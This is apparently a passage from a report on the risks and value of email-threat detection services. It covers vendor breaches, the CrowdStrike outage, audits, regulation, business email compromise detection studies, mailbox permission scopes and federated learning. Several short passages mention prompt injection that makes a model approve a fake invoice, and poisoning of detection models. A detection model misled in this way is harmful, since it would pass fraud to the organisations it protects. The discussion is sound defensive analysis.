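Trend Micro installs each update in a staging environment, a test copy of the service, before moving it to production. It also requires a written plan for reversing each change. These precautions matter even when no attacker is involved.

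### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike's Falcon protects computers rather than mailboxes, but like an email filter it needs frequent updates to recognise new attacks. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the machine. The company sends Falcon small files of patterns to look for, which it classes as configuration data, not code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the Windows crashes of July 19, 2024 to a missing value. In February, the company had introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but its program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for months because every pattern had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never looked for a 21st value. On July 19, a new pattern required one. An automatic checker passed the file because it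 was written to expect all 21 values. On customers' computers, the program tried to read past the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

The file was live for 78 minutes, but more than eight million devices crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it didn't fix the machines that had already crashed. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online ten days later. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike said it had released the file partly because a test in March and several earlier files had gone well.

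CrowdStrike then made these changes:

- The tool that builds the program now checks that the number of fields matches the number of values.
- The program checks the length of its list before reading from it.
- Tests put a real pattern in every field, where they had previously used a wildcard in the last one.
- New files go to a small "canary" group first, then to successively larger groups, with time to watch for problems at each stage.
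- Customers can choose when and where to install the files.
- Two outside companies are reviewing the program's code, and CrowdStrike commissioned an independent review of its whole release process.

The canary group was probably the most valuable addition, because a small first release can expose mistakes nobody has thought of, while the first two changes fix this particular one. Computers crashed as soon as Windows sent the program a relevant event, so even a short trial should have revealed the problem.

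A faulty email rule could do damage without crashing anything. If it crashed a gateway, most messages would still arrive, but late, because sending servers normally keep trying for days. If it classified ordinary invoices as malicious, an API-integrated service could remove them from thousands of organisations' inboxes within minutes. The vendor therefore needs to monitor how much mail each new rule or model quarantines, as well as whether the software keeps running. Rolling back the rule won't return the invoices, so the service must also record which messages it moved and be able to restore them.

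A gradual release does less against a deliberate backdoor, which can stay inactive until it has reached every customer. It also delays protection against new scams. A vendor could therefore use a shorter rollout for rules that only add a warning than for rules that delete mail. It could also run a new model alongside the old one before letting it affect delivery, as Proofpoint does. As evidence, a buyer could ask for the record of a recent rollback, including how long the vendor took to notice the problem and whether it restored the affected mail.

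### What audits and tests examine

Vendors usually offer a SOC 2 report first. For this report, an outside auditor examines the vendor's controls for security and, if the vendor includes them, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. For example, the auditor might sample staff requests to open customer data and check that each had approval, but wouldn't normally try to break the parser.

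ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Certification means an auditor found a working system for identifying risks, choosing controls and reviewing them, in areas such as staff access and incident handling. Trend Micro has this certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, and publishes a summary called a SOC 3 report. Abnormal shares its SOC 2 report under a non-disclosure agreement. For either kind of audit, the customer should check that the scope includes the email product and read any exceptions the auditor recorded.

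The value of a penetration test depends on where the testers start and what they may attack. Material complains that some vendors' tests amount to a three-page report on an automated scan of the public website. Its own testers begin with root access to several employees' computers, which shows how far an intruder could get after a successful phishing attack. Trend Micro has its web application tested at least once a year. Neither company's description includes sending hostile attachments through the detection pipeline, the route intruders used to enter Barracuda's gateways.

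Bug bounties pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and Material runs one. These programmes can attract people with skills the vendor's testers lack, and continue between annual audits. But researchers tend to look where the programme pays and where they can get access. A vendor's rules may exclude an email that only causes the model to return a wrong verdict.

The largest omission is testing for attacks on models. Trend Micro and Material describe tests of their software and networks, but no attempts at prompt injection, model extraction or data poisoning. Abnormal refers customers elsewhere for information about its AI. A useful test report would give the date, the model version, the number and kinds of attacks, and the success rate for each, including refusals and unreadable answers. The date would help customers tell whether the vendor has changed the model or prompt since the test.

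Any certification can quickly become out of date, as CrowdStrike's case shows. Each Windows release of Falcon passed extensive tests for a Microsoft certification programme, but the tests used the pattern files current at the time, and the file that caused the crashes came later. An email service can likewise change its rules several times a day between annual audits.

### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. Before then, companies disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary arrangements (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026).

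A manufacturer must now report to public authorities any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting and any severe incident affecting a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. The definition of a severe incident in McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* includes an intrusion that could let someone insert malicious code. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no number of hours for that.

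An email gateway appliance clearly counts as a product. Cisco disclosed its exploited SQL injection flaw three days after the reporting duties began, so a flaw of that kind is now reportable. The flaws Cisco found through internal testing would not be reportable because, according to TechTarget, the rules exclude vulnerabilities patched before they are exploited.

The Act's coverage of cloud services is less clear. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Act covers a product's "remote data processing solutions", meaning cloud functions that the product depends on. A gateway's online file check would probably qualify, but an API-integrated service that customers use without installing anything probably falls outside the Act. EU data protection law would still require that service's vendor to tell customers about a personal data breach without undue delay. The Act's secure-design requirements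 don't apply until December 11, 2027.

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive issued in June, tightened the patching rules for US federal civilian agencies. Agencies must set deadlines based on whether the system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether the flaw gives them partial or total control. Cisco's two exploited message flaws of 2026 both require quick action under these criteria. For the SQL injection flaw, CISA required agencies to check for signs of a break-in as well as patch, according to Intruder.

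The directive doesn't bind vendors directly. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) reports that CISA told agencies to review their contracts with the companies that run systems for them. Cloud vendors also face pressure from FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP (2026) makes new vulnerability rules mandatory on December 7, 2026, the same day agencies must start following the directive's deadlines. Vendors that need longer can keep their certification under a correction plan that FedRAMP shares with all agencies, but only until March 7, 2027.

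Private customers have no right to the federal deadlines, though they may benefit from them if a vendor uses the same software for everyone. Trend Micro's policy allows a month to fix a critical vulnerability or reduce its risk, while CISA gave agencies three days for the Cisco flaw. Trend Micro may well act faster when attackers are already using a flaw, and a customer could ask for a faster deadline in the contract.

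Neither set of rules does much to address attacks on models. CISA's directive relies on CVE identifiers. The weakness behind Proof Pudding received one, but a sentence that makes a model approve a fake invoice usually won't.

The table rates each control against six kinds of compromise. "Strong" means the control, if well run, would usually prevent the compromise or most of the damage. "Partial" means the control limits the damage or works only in some cases. The ratings are judgements based on the designs and incidents described above.

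| Control | Captured scanner | Copied storage | Stolen mailbox credentials | Misuse by staff | Harmful update | Misled or poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser isolation | Strong | – | Partial | – | – | – |
| Credential protection | Partial | – | Strong | Partial | – | – |
| Separate project for each customer | Partial | Partial | Partial, if each has its own key | Partial | – | – |
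| Encryption of stored mail | – | Partial | – | – | – | – |
| Hardware-isolated processing | – | – | – | Partial, mainly against the cloud host | – | – |
| Short retention | Partial | Strong | – | Partial | – | – |
| Approval and logging of staff access | – | Partial | – | Strong | – | – |
| Reviewed and signed changes | – | – | – | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Staged release and rollback | – | – | – | – | Strong for faults, partial for backdoors | Partial |
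| Injection and poisoning defences | – | – | – | – | – | Partial |

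## What does wider access to mail add to detection?

An organisation could avoid much of the risk described so far by letting its detection service read less mail. The service would then miss some attacks, and how many would depend on which mail it could no longer read.

Wide access matters most for fraud that contains nothing malicious to scan, such as business email compromise. In 2025, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints received nearly eight times as many complaints of phishing and spoofing as of business email compromise (IC3, 2026). But only investment fraud caused larger reported losses than business email compromise, according to CyberScoop. Victims of business email compromise reported losing $3.05 billion in 24,768 complaints. That averages about $123,000 per complaint, though a few very large thefts probably raise the average well above the typical loss. The figures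 cover only crimes reported to the FBI, and they don't measure how many of the frauds a service with more access would have stopped.

### Fraud that only past correspondence gives away

Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier, emails a company's accounts clerk from a webmail address and asks for the next payment to go to a new bank account. The email has no link or attachment and passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, so the best clue is that the supplier has never used this address. An API-integrated service can learn this from past correspondence. It can also read internal mail, which a gateway usually misses, including messages sent from a colleague's hijacked account.

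Two studies from 2019 tested this approach on a large scale. Barracuda, which sells such a service, had a part in both.

### Outsiders posing as employees

*High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) describes BEC-Guard, a detector in Barracuda's Sentinel product. All six authors worked for the company. BEC-Guard looks for outsiders who impersonate employees. In a random sample of 3,000 such attacks, about 60% contained no link. About 47% asked for a wire transfer, and another 12% only tried to start a conversation, for example by asking whether the recipient was free for something urgent.

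The researchers had a year of mail from 1,500 customers, totalling 2.5 billion emails in 2 million mailboxes. They built a two-stage detector. The first stage reads only the header, checking how often the sender's name has appeared with that address in the organisation's past mail and whether replies would go to a different address. An email in the chief executive's name from an unfamiliar address looks like impersonation, but it may come from the chief executive's personal account.

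The second stage therefore reads the subject and body of the emails that the first stage flagged. It scores each word, with higher scores for words that are frequent in this email but rare in others, and then compares the result with labelled examples. If the email has a link, a separate model checks how popular and how new the linked website is.

To test BEC-Guard, the researchers took 200 million emails from several hundred organisations and found 4,221 attacks among them. They used half of the data for training and half for testing.

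| Data used | Attacks caught | Alerts that were real attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header and sender history | 100% | 11.7% | 1 in 6,300 emails |
| Header, sender history and body | 96.9% | 98.2% | 1 in 5.26 million emails |

In a company where 10,000 employees each receive 100 emails a day, the first stage alone would raise about 160 false alarms a day, while the two stages together would raise about one every five days. Adding the second stage, which reads the body, therefore made it practical to quarantine mail automatically. It also let through about 3% of the attacks, including one that asked for gift cards, a request that appeared in none of the attacks in the training data.

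The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers found the attacks by searching headers for signs of impersonation, which left out any attack without them. They also looked at five organisations that had reported missed attacks, where BEC-Guard had caught 60 attacks in the month concerned and missed five. Two of the missed attacks impersonated people outside the organisation, which BEC-Guard wasn't designed to detect. The clerk's false supplier would have got past it for the same reason, although Cidon and colleagues suggest that the method could also learn from outsiders' mail.

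The table shows the gain from reading the body but not the gain from sender history, because both versions used the history. That history was fairly narrow, consisting of counts of names and addresses rather than the wording of old emails. The second stage had to read only about 2 in every 10,000 new messages, though the researchers needed the full text of many emails to train it.

Cidon and colleagues argue that a gateway would have to watch mail for at least several months before it could do the same, and that it typically can't see internal mail at all. The point about internal mail is stronger, because they also found that BEC-Guard worked well with only a month of history, and a gateway could collect that much incoming mail fairly soon after installation.

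### Phishing from a colleague's account

In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019), Ho, Cidon and colleagues studied attackers who hijack an employee's account and use it to phish other people. Four of the eight authors worked at Barracuda, which supplied customers' mail and a list of about 150 phrases common in phishing. Only authorised Barracuda employees could read the emails.

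The data covered 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The table shows how heavily the detector relied on each feature of an email.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Obscurity of the least popular website it links to | 0.42 |
| Number of recipients | 0.34 |
| Similarity to a group of recipients from the past month | 0.17 |
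| Presence of a suspicious phrase | 0.06 |
| How rarely colleagues had linked to the website | 0.01 |

The detector measures the similarity of two groups of recipients by dividing the number of people in both by the number in at least one. If a new email goes to 40 people and the closest earlier one went to 20 of them and nobody else, the similarity is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. A low score suggests that the sender assembled an unusual list, as an attacker working through an address book might.

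On mail from July to October, the detector caught 96 of 110 known incidents (87.3%), including 49 that nobody had reported. It raised 316 false alarms in 87.4 million emails, or fewer than four per million. Real attacks were so rare that about three in four alerts were still false, but 44 of the organisations had no false alarms.

These attacks were fairly common. Of 69 randomly chosen organisations, 10 had at least one in seven months. At least 11% of the attackers went on to take over another employee's account.

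The detector looked only for malicious links, and Ho and colleagues warn that their set of known attacks over-represents those sent to many people. If a fraudster used a colleague's account to ask only the clerk to pay an invoice, the email would have neither of the two strongest signs of an attack, an obscure link and a long list of recipients. The study is good evidence that access to internal mail helps detect malicious links sent to many people, but it gives little reason to expect the same success against a payment request sent to one person.

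The two features that depend on the organisation's past mail have a combined weight of only 0.18, which suggests that most of the gain came from seeing internal mail and much less from keeping a record of it. However, the weights don't show how many attacks the detector would miss without those features.

### Does generative AI weaken behavioural signals?

In October 2026, Proofpoint argued that signals based on past behaviour are weakening (The Hacker News, *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports*, 2026). Attackers used to reuse templates because research, translation and writing took time. With generative AI, they can write fluently in any language, imitate a particular person and send every recipient a different message. Proofpoint concludes that filters should assess a message's purpose, because checking whether it looks unusual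 no longer works as well.

Proofpoint's main example is an attacker who wrote to more than 30 estate agents at one company. Each email asked about a different property and came from a different account that had no history with the agents, but every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting. In one case, an enquiry arrived at 2:58 a.m. and the invitation followed 13 minutes later. The link went to a genuine Google address that redirected the agent to an unrelated site.

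Vendors of behaviour-based products draw the opposite conclusion from the same trend. Abnormal AI's *Cheap AI Attacks Are Here* argues that too many advanced attacks now arrive for human analysts to handle, and that software can catch them by comparing mail with a baseline of normal activity. Darktrace also recommends behavioural analysis, arguing that fixed rules and signatures struggle with new attacks.

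Abnormal, Darktrace and Proofpoint each recommend what they sell, but their products differ less than their slogans do. Abnormal and Darktrace built their email products around models of normal behaviour. Proofpoint, which competes with them, markets "intent-based" detection but also sells behavioural detection. Proofpoint says its product range includes a relationship graph that looks for changes in how users communicate, and its *Stop Novel Attacks with Intent-Based AI Threat Detection* describes combining several behavioural models.

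Selena Larson, one of Proofpoint's own researchers, has also questioned how much AI helps attackers. In a November talk, reported in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026), she called the idea that AI automatically improves attackers "marketing nonsense". She described a fraud group, TA4903, whose emails got worse after it adopted AI. The text often didn't match the subject or the attachment, and was sometimes missing. Proofpoint's *2026* (2026), a December blog post, likewise describes the reality as "much sloppier" than the hype. A few attackers may still use AI well while most use it badly, so the estate agents' case could be real but unusual.

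Generative AI also affects some behavioural signals more than others. It can copy the supplier's tone, which makes awkward wording a weaker clue, although Cidon and colleagues were already warning against relying too much on style in 2019. It can't add a new address to two years of old emails, but it can help an attacker make that address look familiar. Cidon and colleagues noted that an attacker could do this by sending hundreds of harmless emails, and thought it would make the fraud take more work, but software can now write those emails in minutes.

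Hijacked accounts are probably a bigger problem than AI for detection based on sender history. In November, The Hacker News described a campaign of malicious calendar invitations, many of them from organisations the recipients already corresponded with. In another campaign, attackers took over 97 Microsoft 365 accounts at 79 organisations between July and September. A model that treats familiar senders as safe may treat these accounts the same way, whether a person or a machine writes the messages.

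In the estate agents' case, the sign of an attack was that 30 people at one company got the same request. A service can detect this only if it has access to mail to all of them, so this case doesn't show that a service can manage with less mail, either. A stranger has no history with the recipient, but that was just as true before AI. Because these messages came from outside the company, a gateway could have detected the pattern as easily as an API-integrated service.

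To settle the dispute, an independent tester would have to run the same detector on headers alone, then add the body, the sender's history and internal mail in turn. The attacks should include comparable messages written by people and by AI, some sent by strangers and some from hijacked accounts. The tester would also have to hold the false-alarm rate constant, because any detector catches more attacks if it can flag more mail. The hardest part would be finding mailboxes with years of real correspondence whose owners would agree to the test. Invented mailboxes are easier to share but may lack the odd habits that cause false alarms, such as a chief executive writing from a personal account.

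### Learning from many customers' mail

Most organisations see too few attacks to train a good model on their own. Cidon and colleagues labelled just over 7,000 attacks from 1,500 organisations, or about five each. Fewer than one email in 50,000 was an attack. At that rate, a company with 100 employees who each receive 100 emails a day would get at most one attack every five days, and would have to find it among tens of thousands of harmless messages.

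A detector trained on mail from some organisations also seems to work at others. Ho and colleagues first trained theirs on mail from 52 organisations. At the 40 others in the study, it caught 91.0% of incidents, with about the same false-alarm rate as in the full test. However, they retrained it every month on attacks from earlier months, apparently including attacks on those 40, so those organisations were completely new to it only at the start.

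A new customer can benefit immediately from what a service has learned from attacks on other organisations, and some of that benefit doesn't require the customer to share its own history. BEC-Guard trained its models on data from all customers together but kept separate counts of names and addresses for each organisation. It pooled only one list, which recorded how common each sender's name was and helped it distinguish impostors from innocent people who shared an employee's name.

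Vendors advertise the size of their pools. Proofpoint says its models process 2.3 trillion emails a year, and IRONSCALES, another email security vendor, cites more than 20,000 analysts across its customers. Neither figure shows how many more attacks the service catches than it would with half as many customers. Wider access probably helps most with new or rare scams, which one customer may see days before the next. It should help less when every victim gets different wording and a different link, because one customer's report then gives the service less to search for in other customers' mail.

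### What an added service catches beyond the built-in filter

A company that uses Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace already has a filter, so an added service is useful only for the attacks that filter misses. Suppose 1,000 attacks arrive in a month and the built-in filter stops 990. A second service that could catch 980 of the 1,000 by itself might catch only 4 of the 10 that got through, so adding it would stop 4 more attacks that month.

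BEC-Guard's results are evidence of a real gain, because all the mail in the study had already gone through a spam filter. But they apply to the filters of 2018, and both filters and attacks have changed since.

Microsoft reports that Defender for Office 365 has a miss rate of 0.003% for malicious emails and a rate of 0.001% for clean emails blocked by mistake (Redmondmag, 2025). The miss rate could be a share of malicious mail or of all mail. If it is a share of all mail, a filter could stay within it while missing every business email compromise attack in Cidon and colleagues' test, where those attacks made up about 0.002% of the mail.

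Microsoft has also compared Defender with rival products every quarter since July 2025. Microsoft says it uses threats observed in customers' mail, and compares organisations that have only Defender with those that also have a gateway in front of it or an API-integrated service behind it. Portal ERP's *Microsoft releases one year of email security benchmark data* (2026) reports that Defender missed fewer serious threats than every gateway in all four quarters, and that the next-best gateway missed 2.5 times more.

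Microsoft says API-integrated services "add incremental coverage". OffSeq's *Microsoft Defender email security benchmarking*, a summary of the year's data, attributes their value to filtering promotional and bulk mail. That saves staff some time, but it is little benefit in exchange for access to every mailbox.

Microsoft has an obvious interest in these results, and some of its choices affect them. Organisations that buy a gateway may also attract different attacks from those that don't. From the second report onwards, Microsoft's assessment of API-integrated services also included malicious mail that Defender removed after delivery. This is reasonable if Defender would have removed the mail anyway, but the recipient may have read it first. Check Point objects in *Prevention Before the Inbox* that its product is meant to stop mail before delivery without a change to the MX record, so its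 limited activity through Microsoft's interface doesn't reflect how much it blocks.

A comparison based on real mail is also limited to attacks that somebody eventually recognised. If a plain-text fraud gets past every filter and the victim never reports it, the comparison won't count it as a miss for any product. Wide access to mail should help most with this kind of fraud.

Independent tests avoid the conflict of interest but cover few products. Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) reports an August 2026 test of Microsoft 365 add-ons that used an "incremental detection rate" to measure what each product adds. That is the right thing to measure, but the report covers only two products, Coro Email Security and Elpha Secure. Half of the products in Virus Bulletin's general email security test that quarter took part privately, with no published results, according to Răileanu and Luca's *VBSpam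 email security comparative review* (2026). A vendor that expects to do badly has good reason to take part privately. Windows Forum's *Microsoft 365 Email Security Compared* (2026) looked at Defender, Proofpoint, Mimecast, Abnormal and Cisco, and found no independently tested winner.

Microsoft's results are of little use to a Google Workspace customer, because Google runs a different filter. Customers of either company can measure how much an added service improves detection by running it in read-only mode for a month or two. Staff would check each message that the service flagged but the built-in filter delivered, leaving out newsletters and anything the filter later removed before someone opened it. They should also count false alarms, because each takes time to investigate.

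A small company might not receive any business email compromise during the trial. Having the service scan a year of old mail instead would give a better estimate, but the vendor would have read that mail before the company knew whether the access was worth granting.

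## How can an organisation limit exposure and keep detection useful?

A customer can limit what a thief would gain from its email-threat detection service by granting fewer permissions, covering fewer mailboxes, or choosing a design that keeps mail out of the vendor's systems. Each choice reduces detection or adds work, but to different degrees. For example, withholding old mail probably reduces detection far less than withholding the text of new messages.

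### Five levels of access

The table runs from least to most access, and each level includes the ones above it. The Microsoft permissions come from Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*, and the Gmail ones come from the list Google publishes for developers.

| Access | Microsoft permission | Gmail permission | What the customer still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
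| Metadata only | Mail.ReadBasic | gmail.metadata | Checks on wording, links and attachments |
| New inbound mail | Mail.Read | gmail.readonly | Detection of attacks from a colleague's hijacked account |
| Internal mail | Mail.Read | gmail.readonly | Knowledge of who normally writes to whom, until the service has watched for a while |
| Past mail | Mail.Read | gmail.readonly | Automatic removal of what the service finds |
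| Moving and deleting | Mail.ReadWrite | gmail.modify | – |

With metadata alone, the service can still detect when a supplier writes from a new address. Such checks may be good enough for a warning label, but BEC-Guard's first stage raised too many false alarms to justify removing messages automatically. Metadata can also be sensitive, since it includes subject lines. Google classes the gmail.metadata permission as "restricted", along with permission to read whole messages, and requires a security assessment for developers that store such data on their servers.

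The next three levels share one permission, Mail.Read, which covers everything in a mailbox regardless of age or sender. A vendor's promise to read only new inbound mail limits only its own software, so a thief with the vendor's credentials could still read the whole mailbox. To enforce the limit, the customer can use an email gateway, or send the service copies of incoming mail and grant it no mailbox permission.

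A customer that sends the service copies of its mail can include internal mail, so the service again has a chance to catch phishing from a colleague's account. The customer can also leave out the archive with little loss of detection, because the service builds its own record as new mail arrives, and BEC-Guard needed only a month of mail. The service would take longer to recognise a supplier who sends one invoice a quarter, so the accounts clerk might see more false warnings in the first year.

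A detection service that can move mail in Gmail can also send it, because Google's gmail.modify permission covers both. A thief who stole the vendor's Google credential could therefore send a fake invoice from an employee's real account. Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite lets a program create, change and delete messages, but sending requires a separate permission, Mail.Send. Gmail also has a broader permission that lets a program delete messages permanently, bypassing the trash. Google tells developers to request it only if they need that power. A detection service rarely should, because it must be able to restore messages it removed by mistake.

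Microsoft customers should also look for EWS.AccessAsApp, which gives a program full access to all mailboxes through Exchange Web Services. This older interface was involved in the Mimecast theft.

### Limiting the service to chosen mailboxes

In Microsoft 365, an administrator can define a set of mailboxes, such as those of one region or group, and give the vendor's program a role that applies only to that set. Microsoft's *Application Access Policies* describes an older method that Microsoft has replaced and advises against for new set-ups.

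The newer method is easy to misconfigure because Exchange adds its own permissions to those granted in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, which normally cover the whole organisation. A program with Mail.Read for every mailbox in Entra ID and for one department in Exchange can read every mailbox. To limit the program to that department, the administrator has to remove the Entra ID grant, which the vendor's usual consent screen may have created. Microsoft's test command ignores Entra ID permissions, so it could report a mailbox as out of scope when the program can still read it.

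Because the grants are additive, a customer can also combine them. It could grant Mail.ReadBasic for the whole organisation and Mail.Read only for staff who handle payments. The service would then check senders everywhere but read message text only where fraud is most likely. The customer should ask before signing whether the vendor's software works with this arrangement.

Google's equivalent is domain-wide delegation, which lets a program act without a user's consent. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* warns that delegation gives a program access to all users' data. Narrower permissions limit the types of data the program can reach but not which users it can impersonate, according to Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices*. Google advises customers to avoid delegation if the program can work without it.

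Programs from Google's Marketplace can avoid this problem. Google's *Install Marketplace apps for your organization* explains that an administrator can make a program available only to certain groups or organisational units. Cronofy's *Restricting Service Account Access* states that the company's calendar product still uses domain-wide delegation but stays within the chosen unit. Email Meter, which analyses email use, also lets customers limit its access to selected groups. Neither product detects threats, so the buyer of a detection service should test the limit by having the vendor try to fetch a message from an excluded mailbox.

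Choosing which mailboxes to exclude from the detection service is difficult. The chief executive's and finance director's mail may be the most sensitive in the company, but fraudsters also have the most reason to target or imitate those two people. A mailbox for confidential staff complaints is a better one to exclude, because it holds sensitive text and nobody uses it to approve payments.

### Keeping mail closer to the customer

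Built-in filtering doesn't require another company to hold the mail, because Microsoft or Google already stores it. The customer doesn't have to grant application permissions to an outside vendor, so no such vendor holds a token that a thief could steal. However, the customer misses any threats that only a second service would have caught, and depends on one company for both its mailboxes and their protection.

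Self-hosted detection keeps messages on machines the customer controls, so a breach of the vendor exposes no stored mail unless the intruder sends out a malicious update. But the customer has to patch the software and isolate its parser, and the Barracuda and Cisco cases show the risk of running a scanner on the customer's own network. A company without the staff to apply an emergency patch within a day or two may be safer with a cloud service.

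Sublime Security lets some customers process email inside their own cloud account, which avoids part of that work because the vendor supplies updates. The customer gains most if it also registers the program in its own tenant and keeps the private key used to access the mailboxes in its own account.

A vendor can also store features extracted from messages instead of the messages themselves. For each supplier, it might keep the known addresses, the usual sending servers and a scrambled version of the bank account number. When an invoice arrives, the service scrambles the account number on it the same way and compares the two. The scrambling needs a secret key held elsewhere, because British account numbers have only eight digits and a thief could otherwise scramble all 100 million possibilities and look for the match.

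Storing only features limits what analysts can do later. If they learn that a link was malicious, they can't search last month's messages for it unless the service kept the links. They also can't calculate a newly invented, better feature for old mail. The service could fetch the original messages again, but it would then need permission to read the mailboxes, which the customer may have hoped to avoid granting. Features can also be revealing, especially embeddings, which attackers can sometimes turn back into text.

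### Training without pooling the mail

Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without sending their emails to a central server. The server sends each organisation a copy of the model. Each trains its copy on its own mail and returns only the changed settings, called an update. The server averages the updates and sends out the result for another round.

In the usual method, organisations with more emails count for more. If organisation *k* has nₖ of the n emails in total and returns settings wₖ, the new shared settings are:

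**w = Σₖ (nₖ ÷ n) wₖ**

Suppose one company with 1,000 emails returns 0.2 for a particular setting, and another with 3,000 returns 0.6. The new shared value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5.

*Evaluation of Federated Learning in Phishing Email Detection* (Thapa, Tang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with about 20,000 emails, half of them phishing. It compared THEMIS, which reads two headers and the body, with BERT, which read only the body. *Multilingual Phishing Email Detection Using Lightweight Federated Learning* (Staples, Cao and colleagues) used a much simpler model on English, French and Russian mail.

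| Study and model | Accuracy with pooled mail | Accuracy with federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Thapa and colleagues, THEMIS | 99.3% | 97.9% with 5 organisations |
| Thapa and colleagues, BERT | 96.2% | 96.1% with 5 organisations |
| Staples and colleagues, logistic regression | 88.9% | 89.4% with 10 participants, 86–87% with many more (up to 60) |

THEMIS's error rate tripled, from 0.7% of emails to 2.1%, while BERT's accuracy barely fell. The simpler model's slight gain in accuracy is probably noise or a result of different training settings. It had only 4,630 training emails, or about 77 per participant when there were 60.

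These accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a model would work in a live email service. With pooled mail or with five organisations, BERT wrongly flagged 0.91% of legitimate messages. In a company that receives a million legitimate emails a day, that would mean 9,100 false alarms daily. The test data was also unusually easy to separate. Most of the phishing came from a collection that contained no legitimate mail, and much of the legitimate mail came from Enron, so a model could score well by learning to tell the collections apart. This may partly explain why adding the subject and content-type headers raised THEMIS's accuracy with pooled mail from 95.1% to 99.3%.

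Thapa and colleagues also gave each of five simulated organisations mail from a different source, and the shared model's accuracy fluctuated widely from round to round. Their split was extreme, since some participants had only phishing and one had only legitimate mail, but real companies' mail also differs a lot. Participants may also analyse different kinds of data. *RankBridge* (2026) gives the example of banks that analyse web addresses and hospitals that analyse email text, whose models can't simply be averaged.

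Joining also didn't always improve accuracy. A participant with about 800 emails of its own reached roughly 98% accuracy on its own mail whether or not it trained with the others, although it got there faster with them. Network traffic was no obstacle, since THEMIS required about 0.19 gigabytes per participant in each round, or less than nine gigabytes over 45 rounds.

### What the updates can reveal

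Federated training keeps personal data on the user's device, but someone who controls the central server can sometimes recover the training text from the model updates each device sends. *Development of an Effective Federated Learning-Based Defense System Against Phishing Attacks* (2026) therefore overstates the protection when it says that keeping data on the device provides "strong privacy guarantees".

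Inside the model, a text is a list of numbers, which the attack recovers by division. When one text activates a unit of the model, training changes each of the unit's weights by the corresponding number times a common factor, and changes another setting, the bias, by the factor alone. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change therefore gives back the numbers. For example, if the numbers are 2 and 5 and the factor is 0.1, the weights change by 0.2 and 0.5 and the bias changes by 0.1.

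Normally, many texts change the same unit and their traces blur together. In *From Efficiency to Leakage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prevented this by having a malicious server alter a small part of the model before sending it out, so that most training examples activated a unit of their own. In the main tests, the server prepared 2,000 such units to capture a victim's 800 examples. The method worked even with secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the sum of all participants' updates.

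Shi and colleagues report recovering 59–79% of the examples, though one combination of model and data in their results gave 53%. The recovered text was nearly perfect with the simplest training method and garbled but understandable with a more common one. The altered model was about as accurate as a normal one, so participants wouldn't have noticed the change from its performance.

The tests covered news, encyclopaedia passages, medical records and maths problems, but not email. The attacker needs sample text similar to the victim's, and recovery fell to 25% in the worst mismatch. For business email, the public Enron collection would be an obvious starting point.

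The attacker in this research is a dishonest vendor or an intruder who has taken over its server. Federated learning is supposed to keep both away from the mail. Participants can inspect the model for signs of tampering, such as identical rows of settings, and can refuse any unexplained change to its structure. They can also add differential privacy, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that federated learning alone can't guarantee privacy.

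Federated learning may also make poisoning harder to investigate. The vendor never sees the training emails, so it can't check whether a participant has labelled a supplier's invoices as spam. Because federated learning changes only how the model learns, an API-integrated service that used it would still need mailbox access to scan new mail.

### When is wider access worth the risk?

A customer can compare the extra fraud that wide access prevents with the extra damage a vendor breach would do:

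**Yearly loss = (1 − d)A + pL**

Here A is the yearly loss from email attacks without the service, d is the share of that loss the service prevents, p is the yearly chance of a vendor breach that affects the customer, and L is the cost of that breach.

The figures below are invented. Suppose A is $400,000. With narrow access, the service prevents 60% of the losses, and a breach would cost $2 million. With wide access, it prevents 75%, and a breach would cost $8 million. The last column lowers that 75% to 65% and changes nothing else.

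| Yearly chance of a breach | Narrow access | Wide access | Wide access, if it prevents only 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $170,000 | $140,000 | $180,000 |
| 1% | $180,000 | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| 2% | $200,000 | $260,000 | $300,000 |
| 4% | $240,000 | $420,000 | $460,000 |

In the original case, wide access saves another $60,000 a year in fraud but adds $6 million to the cost of a breach. The two options have the same expected cost when p = 60,000 ÷ 6,000,000 = 1%, and wide access is better below that. At 4%, the customer would lose less with no service.

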